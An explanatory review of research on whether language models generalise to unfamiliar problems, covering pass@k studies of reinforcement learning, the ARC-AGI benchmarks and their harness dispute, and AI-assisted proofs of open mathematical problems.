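Card-sorting tests measure switching more directly. The player sorts cards by a rule such as colour or shape, learns after each card whether the choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, was only 25.1% accurate after a change from colour to shape. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a later experiment in which all but one of the models did significantly better than people. However, the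 player only has to choose among a few obvious rules, and feedback shows at once that the old rule has stopped working, whereas nothing in the quintic problem points to the substitution.

Models have more trouble when the prompt favours a particular answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models five programming problems, with 50 attempts at each, and counted how often their solutions matched one written by a person. Without seeing that solution, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.6 never matched it. When the user suggested it, GPT-4.1 matched it in all 50 attempts on three of the problems, and Claude 4.6 did so on four. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected. A single example in the prompt was enough to displace the approach the model would otherwise have used, though some of the differences were small, such as using one kind of loop instead of another.

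The Einstellung effect is the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it doesn't fit. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for it with medical cases in which subtle evidence rules out the diagnosis that the symptoms first suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose this initial diagnosis 60.9% of the time, more often than some weaker models, and larger models were generally no more resistant. The cases require a different conclusion rather than a different method, so they are only indirect evidence about problem solving. The results suggest, however, that greater knowledge can make a familiar answer harder to give up.

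### Asking for a second method

Some tests explicitly require alternative solutions. *CreativityPrism* (2025) gives the model a problem with some typical solutions and requires a new one. The result depends heavily on what counts as different. Using geometry instead of algebra counts, and is a clear change of method, but so does giving a much simpler or more complex solution. By that standard, two solutions that both divide the problem into cases could count as different methods if one is much longer.

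*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tries to separate real changes of method from changes of presentation. It compares a model trained to vary its approach with one trained to vary its format. When each gave one solution per problem, they did about equally well (69.0% and 68.3%). Their results differed when they gave three solutions in one response:

| Test and measure | Trained to vary format | Trained to vary approach |
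| --- | --- | --- |
| OlympiadBench, average accuracy | 55.5% | 67.6% |
| OlympiadBench, at least one correct | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| AIME, average accuracy | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| AIME, at least one correct | 58.3% | 56.7% |

If trying new approaches let the model solve problems it would otherwise fail, it should solve a larger share of problems at least once. That share rose by only 4 points on OlympiadBench and fell slightly on AIME. Most of the improvement came from problems that the other model also solved at least once, where this model got more of its three solutions right. Its answers are therefore more dependable, but this is weak evidence that it can find a new method when its usual one fails.

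Prompts can encourage variety without further training. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that asking models for wild or unconventional ideas made their suggestions moderately more novel, although the models still tended to converge on familiar ideas. Unlike an unconventional idea, a new mathematical method also has to solve a problem.

### Problems with no known general method

None of these tests can rule out that the model learned the "new" method in pretraining. In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) instead look for problems that no known general procedure can solve. Each problem concerns a set with one operation, ◇, which combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The model is given a law that the operation must obey, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. It must decide whether a set with at least two elements can satisfy the law, and prove its answer.

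If a suitable finite set exists, a computer can find it by trying larger and larger sets. Xie and colleagues therefore keep only laws for which they have a computer-checked proof that no such finite set exists. The proof uses the fact that on a finite set, a function that never gives the same output twice must reach every element. This is not always true of infinite sets. For example, adding 1 to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on never gives the same output twice, but it never gives 0.

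For the remaining laws, the solver must either prove that all elements are equal or construct an infinite set that obeys the law. A program checks the answer. Eight configurations of leading automated provers settled only 2.2% of the 4,141 laws that had survived an earlier screening, and giving each prover 20 times as much computing power added 0.6%. The strongest reasoning model tested solved 14% of the problems that called for a proof and none that called for a construction.

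The 14% does not require a new method, because a systematic search will eventually find any such proof. The constructions are the real test, because success on them would be good evidence of a solution tailored to the problem. However, Xie and colleagues generate new laws by extending known ones, so some constructions might only require adapting a known example.

The score of zero is harder to interpret, because the test has no equally difficult problems that a familiar method can solve. A language model had already settled Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in 2026 with a construction that people had missed for about 80 years, so the score doesn't show that language models can't construct new mathematical objects.

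## Does reinforcement learning create new methods or select existing ones?

Researchers can also reward a model for solving a kind of problem it could not solve before. If it then solves similar problems, the question is where its method came from, rather than whether a skill transfers. Training may have given the model a new method or led it to use one it already had. In most experiments, reinforcement learning has taught models to choose better among known methods and to carry them out more reliably. It has also taught a model to solve a family of puzzles that it had never been seen to solve, though the model already knew about the kind of method it used.

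### Comparing models over many attempts

Researchers usually compare the base model with the reinforcement-trained model on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the base model catches up as k grows, training has mostly made answers it could already produce more likely. Training may have added a new method if the base model never succeeds even at large k.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) interprets pass@k the same way. It also gives a reason to expect selection. When every attempt at a problem fails, standard reinforcement learning has no successful reasoning to reinforce.

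A base model can outperform the trained one when each gets many attempts per problem. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Training then raises average pass@1 from 5% to 45% but lowers pass@256 from nearly 100% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They drew 128 answers per problem on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts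 grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of maths with pictures gave similar results.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed its scores:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
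| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The columns for the training problems matter most here. The model earned rewards on these problems, and its pass@1 on them more than quadrupled, but with 256 attempts at each, it could solve slightly fewer of them than before training.

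However, base models do not always outperform RL-trained models at large k. The table shows only one training algorithm, GRPO. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six slightly exceeded it on MATH500, an easier test. Most of these differences were about a point or less. Overall, moderate training greatly raised pass@1 and barely changed pass@256, while longer training with GRPO lowered pass@256.

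The problems each model solved also suggest that reinforcement learning selects existing methods. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 solved by both.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On AIME, after they removed problems that seemed easy to guess, the base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, it had produced at least one for 24 of 25 problems.

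Even a solution printed as correct depended partly on luck. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of a ring, golf clubs, a spade and a bag of sweets. The base model sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The base model evidently had the method but did not carry it out reliably.

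Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens. A low value means that the model finds the text predictable. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was already there. This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens, so it can hide a single unlikely step. In a 1,000-token solution, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

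In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above its base model at every k, so the pass@k test can detect a gain at large k when training produces one.

A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports the view that reinforcement learning selects existing methods. It covers 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before brief reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts, and already had a 23.5% chance of solving one on a single try. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

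### Teaching a model one method or two

These comparisons can't show which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman controlled that prior knowledge in experiments with arithmetic modulo 11, where each problem is to find either a result or an unknown starting number.

Suppose that, modulo 11, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. A model reasoning forward writes x + 4 = 3 and solves for x. A model reasoning backward starts from 3 and subtracts 1 and then 3 to get −1, which is 10 modulo 11. Forward reasoning is the natural choice for calculating results, and backward reasoning for finding unknowns.

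Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, using problems with two to five operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning:

| Method taught | Calculating a result | Finding an unknown | All problems |
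| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods learned to match the method to the problem within about 40 training steps. The others mastered the problems that suited their method but made no progress on the rest, so they stalled near 60% and 50%.

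Some of the gains came from carrying out an existing method more reliably, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy improvement. The backward-only model had no other method to select, yet its accuracy at finding unknowns rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. The gains depended on training with harder problems. When reinforcement learning used only problems with two to five operations, the two-method model reached just 60.0% on the longer problems, and the other two models got slightly worse.

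Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge, but one was unlikely to in this experiment. With 11 possible answers, guessing succeeds about 9% of the time, so a model that scores 11% on a type of problem earns many of its rewards by luck. The narrow fine-tuning may also have discouraged alternatives. Qwen's pretraining data surely included ordinary step-by-step calculation, yet the backward-only model never returned to it. The experiment shows what happens when a model's attempts don't include a suitable method, but not whether a different form of training could lead it to one, which the researchers leave open.

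### From no successes to a perfect score

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than select existing methods comes from DELTA's Manufactoria puzzles, which involve robots with coloured tapes. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 742 puzzles from one family, about tapes that contain a given sequence. Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles.

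Rewarding only programs that passed every test case failed because all the attempts earned zero, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Sun, Cao and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test.

That was enough to get started. The researchers then switched back to rewarding only complete successes. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. On the 100 test puzzles, the model's score went from 0% to 100%. A larger model from a different family, Nemotron-14B, showed the same plateau and sudden rise in training.

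Sun, Cao and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for the delayed and sudden generalisation that researchers had seen in small networks, and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. But a gradual process can produce the same curve. Each training step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, the model has less than one success per step to learn from, on average. At 10%, it has about 77. Successes make further successes more likely, so progress can be very slow for hundreds of steps and then speed up without any single moment of discovery.

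Saving successful solutions and reusing them when the same puzzle came up again made the rise happen earlier. So did showing the model which test cases its program had failed and letting it continue. However, reusing solutions slowed the later stage of learning, and the feedback made training less stable.

The recipe failed on a harder family, in which the factory must put a sequence such as BR at the front of the tape. Partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed all the tests. Partial credit helps only if earning more of it eventually leads to a complete solution.

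### What can zero successes prove?

If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1%, the probability that it fails all of 128 attempts is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Failing every attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem. After 128 failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 2.3%.

The Manufactoria result is much stronger because it covers 100 puzzles. The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, which puts an upper limit of about 0.023% on its average success rate, even if some puzzles are easier than others. Its average success rate was therefore far below 1%, and ordinary sampling could not have matched the trained model.

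The result still doesn't prove that the success rate was zero. Training involves far more attempts than the test did, with 768 attempts in each of 450 steps, or 345,600 in total. At a success rate of 0.023%, about 80 of these would succeed. Reinforcement learning could in principle build on solutions that were too rare to appear in the test, although the model made no progress until partial credit had changed what it was likely to write.

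### Why the number of solvable problems can rise or fall

On ordinary benchmarks, an average pass@k can hide new successes behind losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard training makes such losses likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already

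1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.

More practice on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Chance can account for some of the newly solved problems. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of no success in 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of at least one in the next 256 even if the model hasn't changed.

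Their experiment with a different form of training is harder to dismiss. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model could learn from these problems without a correct attempt because wrong answers received a reward of −1. This penalty makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and other answers more likely, which looks more like searching among answers the model could already give than creating a new method.

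Chen, Zheng and colleagues developed this idea into a training method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. The trained model's pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, but the gain was 0.4 points or less on three of them. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. The method clearly avoids most of the usual loss, but the evidence that it expands what the model can solve is weaker.

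Longer training may also help. ProRL, a 2025 project, applied reinforcement learning for an unusually long time and reported that the trained model could solve problems that its base model could not. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues, the gains came on two-dimensional letter puzzles, which the base model did poorly on. ProRL's training set was large and varied, which makes it hard to tell how any new strategy arose.

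*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found changes in both directions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems and drew 1,024 answers to each test problem before and after training.

| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 73% → 87% | 98% → 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20% → 26% | 63% → 64% |
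| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |

The AIME changes are too small to support a general claim. On AIME 2024, the trained model did not solve two problems that the base model had solved three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. One of these was the question about black and white chips that OMEGA uses to test whether models can combine skills. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two problems that the base model had not, one 24 times and the other once.

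BoxNet provides stronger evidence of a change in ability, although it tests transfer, since the training contained only maths. Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on the same problems, and its successes on one BoxNet task rose from 0 to 749 in 1,024 attempts. The task was to deliver three boxes, one of which had to visit a neighbouring square first. In the attempts they compared, the original model's plan delivered one box and the trained model's delivered all three. With no successes in 1,024 attempts, the original model's true success rate could still have been as high as about 0.29%, so the rate rose at least 250-fold.

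Training can also make a model lose a useful method. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to Qwen's training, the model stopped solving a task that asked for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model had solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. A successful program sorted the list first, which avoids going through every pair. After training, every program the model wrote was too slow. On another task, about switching on lamps, the same training raised successes from 0 to 74.

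Cheng and colleagues compared methods directly by having a language model group solutions to 240 problems by main idea, with 16 solutions from each model per problem. Maths training reduced the average number of methods per problem from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming problem, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it.

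Sixteen solutions are too few to show that a method is new, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. Even the binary-search example is compatible with a base rate of up to 17%. An increase in pass@1,024 doesn't require a new method either. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1,024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%.

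Cheng and colleagues prove a more general version of this in a mathematical model where training changes only how often a language model picks each strategy from a fixed list. The number of solvable problems can rise or fall, depending on which strategies become more frequent. Selection alone could therefore explain both results, but the proof doesn't establish that it did, because it assumes that training can't create new strategies.

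### Does a skill built from known steps count as new?

More sampling can't settle the question, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. If "already in the base model" includes everything with a probability above zero, reinforcement learning can never add anything, so the phrase is useful only with a realistic limit on the number of attempts.

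By that standard, joining known steps can produce a new ability. Suppose a program requires ten decisions, and the model gets each right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right about once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare for anyone to find the program by sampling. If partial credit lets the model improve one decision at a time, it can learn to write the program reliably.

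Something like this probably happened in Manufactoria. In the failed attempt that Sun, Cao and colleagues show, the untrained model already proposed the right kind of machine, but it got some transitions wrong and left out the keywords that the puzzle's language requires for each part that reads the tape. The trained model's program corrects both faults. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to carry out a known idea in an unfamiliar notation, which is more than raising the probability of an answer it could already find but less than inventing a method.

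The harder family of puzzles that stayed at zero would be a better test of invention. A factory can add symbols only at the back of the tape, so it can't write BR directly at the front. One solution is to add a yellow marker and then BR at the back, move the original symbols one by one from the front to the back, and remove the marker when it reaches the front. Researchers could check whether any of the base model's failed attempts contain this idea or another that would work. If none did, and the model learned to solve the puzzles without related practice, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had led it to a method it was not already trying. The model could still have learned the idea in pretraining, since markers are standard in programs for simple tape machines.

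## How well do the strongest models handle unfamiliar tasks?

By late 2026, the strongest models could solve almost every hidden puzzle in ARC-AGI, the best-known test of unfamiliar tasks, and had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results are harder to interpret than those of small controlled studies, because outside testers don't know what the models were trained on.

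### How ARC-AGI tests novelty

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 kept this format in 2025 but made the rules more complex. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs all three tests and holds yearly competitions based on them.

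The ARC-AGI tasks need only concepts that children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects, simple geometry and arithmetic with small numbers (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). ARC-AGI-3 also avoids letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Knowing more facts should therefore not help a model, and a lack of facts can't explain its failures.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which only 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public set gives little advantage.

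The designers also needed the games to differ from one another, so they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions take 200 lines each, for example, and a single 200-line program solves both games, the games are too similar. This check compares a game only with the rest of the collection, so it can't show that the game differs from everything in a model's training data. For that, the designers had to rely on avoiding resemblances to existing games.

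The ARC Prize Foundation tested every ARC-AGI-3 game on about ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two people finished on their first attempt. This ensures that a game is solvable without special training, but many people still fail. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

### One game and how it is scored

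In vc33, a public ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to change the volumes of objects until their levels match set heights, but isn't told this. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and it changes only when the player acts. In any ARC-AGI-3 game, the player can use at most five keys, an undo key and cell selection. The player can finish the first level of vc33 in fewer than five actions and learns from it how the game responds. The sixth level takes about 50 actions. Six of the ten people who tried vc33 finished all seven levels.

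The score depends on how many actions the player uses, so blind trial and error earns little. Let h be the number of actions that a typical successful person needed on a level, and a the number that the model needed. The level's score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level. The technical report's text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1.

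Suppose a model matches people on the first five levels of vc33, takes 100 actions instead of 50 on the sixth and never finishes the seventh. The weights add up to 28, so its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 × 0.25) / 28 ≈ 59%.

The final score is the average over all games, with each game capped at 100%. A model can get a final score of 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, because it can make up for an inefficient level by scoring up to 115% on others. ARC Prize's interpretation of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level is therefore slightly too strong.

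The 100% human baseline is also higher than an average person's score, because it comes only from people who finished the level. The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the games" means at least two people finished each one. Using the published game records, OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

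### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on hidden games, the highest of four leading models. A model would get about that score if it matched people on the first level of one game in ten and completed no other levels. Scores rose quickly over the summer. The table combines the foundation's figures with standard-harness scores for the last three models, which come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

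| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page doesn't list the harness used for each score. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is in the last column because it is well above the model's standard score. The same page lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which came out two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol.

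The way models played also changed. In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored below 0.5%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the models understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole, and how they mistook new games for ones they knew from training. By July, Claude Opus 5 was translating games into algebraic notation, according to the technology news site The Decoder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

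Astra writes down a game's rules, tests them and then plans. This method works for many games, so its use is better evidence of generalisation than a high score alone. But Astra may have learned the method by practising on other games, and its shorthand doesn't show where the method came from.

### Which score measures the model?

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from the harness, which controls, among other things, what information the model retains. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The alternative, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories.

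The foundation prefers a minimal harness because a more elaborate one can contain its designer's understanding of the games. Before the launch, it took a harness that a Duke University team had built while working with three public games and tested it on others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it in a variant of one game, but scored 0% either way in another game. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't measure general ability. It also wanted to compare all companies' models under the same conditions, and repeated this point in reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder.

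OpenAI objected to the standard harness because it deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh from only a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that limit allows only about 42 screens, fewer than the number of actions in the sixth level of vc33. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

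The comparison with people supports OpenAI's case for preserving a model's reasoning. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so letting a model do the same gives it no unfair advantage. Preserved reasoning also contains no hints about the games, unlike a harness tuned to them.

Constantin (2026) argues the opposite in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, citing a run in which GPT-6 Astra used the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none and still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. This shows that memory mattered more than reasoning effort, but it doesn't show that the adapter solved the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same kind of memory in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3% on easier games, so most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the model.

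The adapter score is the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because a model that forgets its own reasoning can fail a game whose rules it had already worked out. The standard score measures how well a model copes with only its own notes. It is the one to use for comparing models, since several now score close to 100% with an adapter. Constantin notes that news reports, including the Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large difference.

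### Had the models practised on similar puzzles?

Even when a benchmark's tasks are hidden, developers can train on similar ones. The ARC grid format has been public since 2019, so a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this millions of times would cover most of the ways to build a puzzle. The hidden puzzles would then be in-distribution, even though no one had leaked them.

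Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, though they can't tell whether it was deliberate. Their main evidence comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model from late 2025. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

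This shows that Gemini 3 recognised the format, but it is weak evidence of heavy training on similar puzzles. The colour code appears in public data and in years of articles and programs about ARC, so a model could learn it from ordinary web text. Chollet and colleagues concede that they don't know how much this familiarity raises scores. Testers could partly measure the effect by giving models the same hidden puzzles with the numbers reassigned or the grids described in another way. A drop in accuracy would show that the model depended on the familiar format, but unchanged accuracy would not rule out earlier training on similar rules.

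On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that the winning competition entry had solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03% a year earlier, as Faisal reported. Three other teams also passed 85%. Competition entries run without internet access, so the private tasks had not passed through a company's servers.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 competition. Several copies of an open language model with 176 billion parameters write and test programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs. In a separate step, the system then inspects the results and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, where the system scored 75.56%, each agent records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It learns about a game only through these files and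 its context, without further training on it.

The 2025 winner instead generated many artificial puzzles and trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which also received extra training on each test puzzle. Both the methods and the underlying models changed between the two years, so the rise from 24% to 91% can't be credited to either alone. Frieder also used reinforcement learning on recordings of the system at work for some submissions. A system that hasn't trained on the test games may still have trained on similar tasks.

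CompressARC shows that a system can solve some ARC tasks without having practised on other puzzles. It has only 76,000 parameters, which start at random values, and it trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, then produces one answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built some assumptions about grids into the network.

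Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so a model that solves 90% of them must be able to infer new rules from a few examples, however much it has practised on similar puzzles. But the score doesn't show that the model would do as well on a kind of task it had never practised. Once a model has trained on enough grid puzzles, a hidden one may only require it to combine familiar operations in a new way, or to apply a familiar combination to a new picture.

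ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for, with few public games and hidden ones that differ from them. Midway through the competition, ARC Prize (2026) reported that one prize-winning competitor had found results on the public games to be a poor guide to results on the hidden ones, which suggests the separation worked. But the foundation released its first games in the summer of 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, so developers had time to generate thousands of similar games. The foundation's technical report lists training on such games as a form of overfitting. People outside the companies don't know whether any of them did this, so they can't tell how much of the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% came from general improvement and how much from targeted practice.

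### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics avoid part of this difficulty, because if no one has proved a statement, its proof can't be in the training data. AI has recently produced several such proofs. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

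A new result doesn't necessarily require a new method, however. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which a language model found in 2026, shows how hard it is to say which kind of generalisation took place. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Paul Erdős proposed a square grid. Since

65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²,

every point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid by that factor makes all these distances equal to 1.

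The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes can be factored further with complex numbers, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying by 17, the next prime of this kind, gives 1,105 and doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But the grid also has to get larger to fit the longer distances, so the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement could do substantially better.

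The model's construction does better by a fixed power of n. It replaces the complex whole numbers a + bi with more elaborate number systems, in which primes split into more factors and so provide more steps of length 1. It then projects the points onto the plane. To keep the points from spreading out too much, the construction requires an endless sequence of such systems with special properties. Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such sequences exist.

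The disproof extends Erdős's idea, because it obtains many equal distances from the factors of primes, as the grid does. It also combines that idea with a theory from another branch of mathematics. The problem also fits OMEGA's description of a transformative one, since no square grid, however large, can refute the conjecture. A solver who knew only grids would have needed a different method, while one who also knew the number theory had to see that it applied. The achievement was to connect the idea and the theory, which human specialists had not done although both were decades old.

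This goes far beyond what the small models managed on OMEGA's problems, where they almost never found a method they had not learned in training. But open problems don't form a fixed set of test questions. Successes are widely reported, but companies rarely publish how many problems a model attempted or how many times it tried each one. When a computer can check the proofs, one success in a million attempts is enough to solve a problem. A list of solved problems is therefore closer to pass@k with a very large k than to a model's usual success rate.

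People may also have contributed. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of what Alpöge and Claude can do together, but without a record of the work, we can't tell from the proof who supplied the decisive idea.

The same model can also do well on one of these tests and badly on another. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can learn simple games. The score was low partly because the model's reasoning was not preserved, but even with preserved reasoning it did worse on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for an average person.

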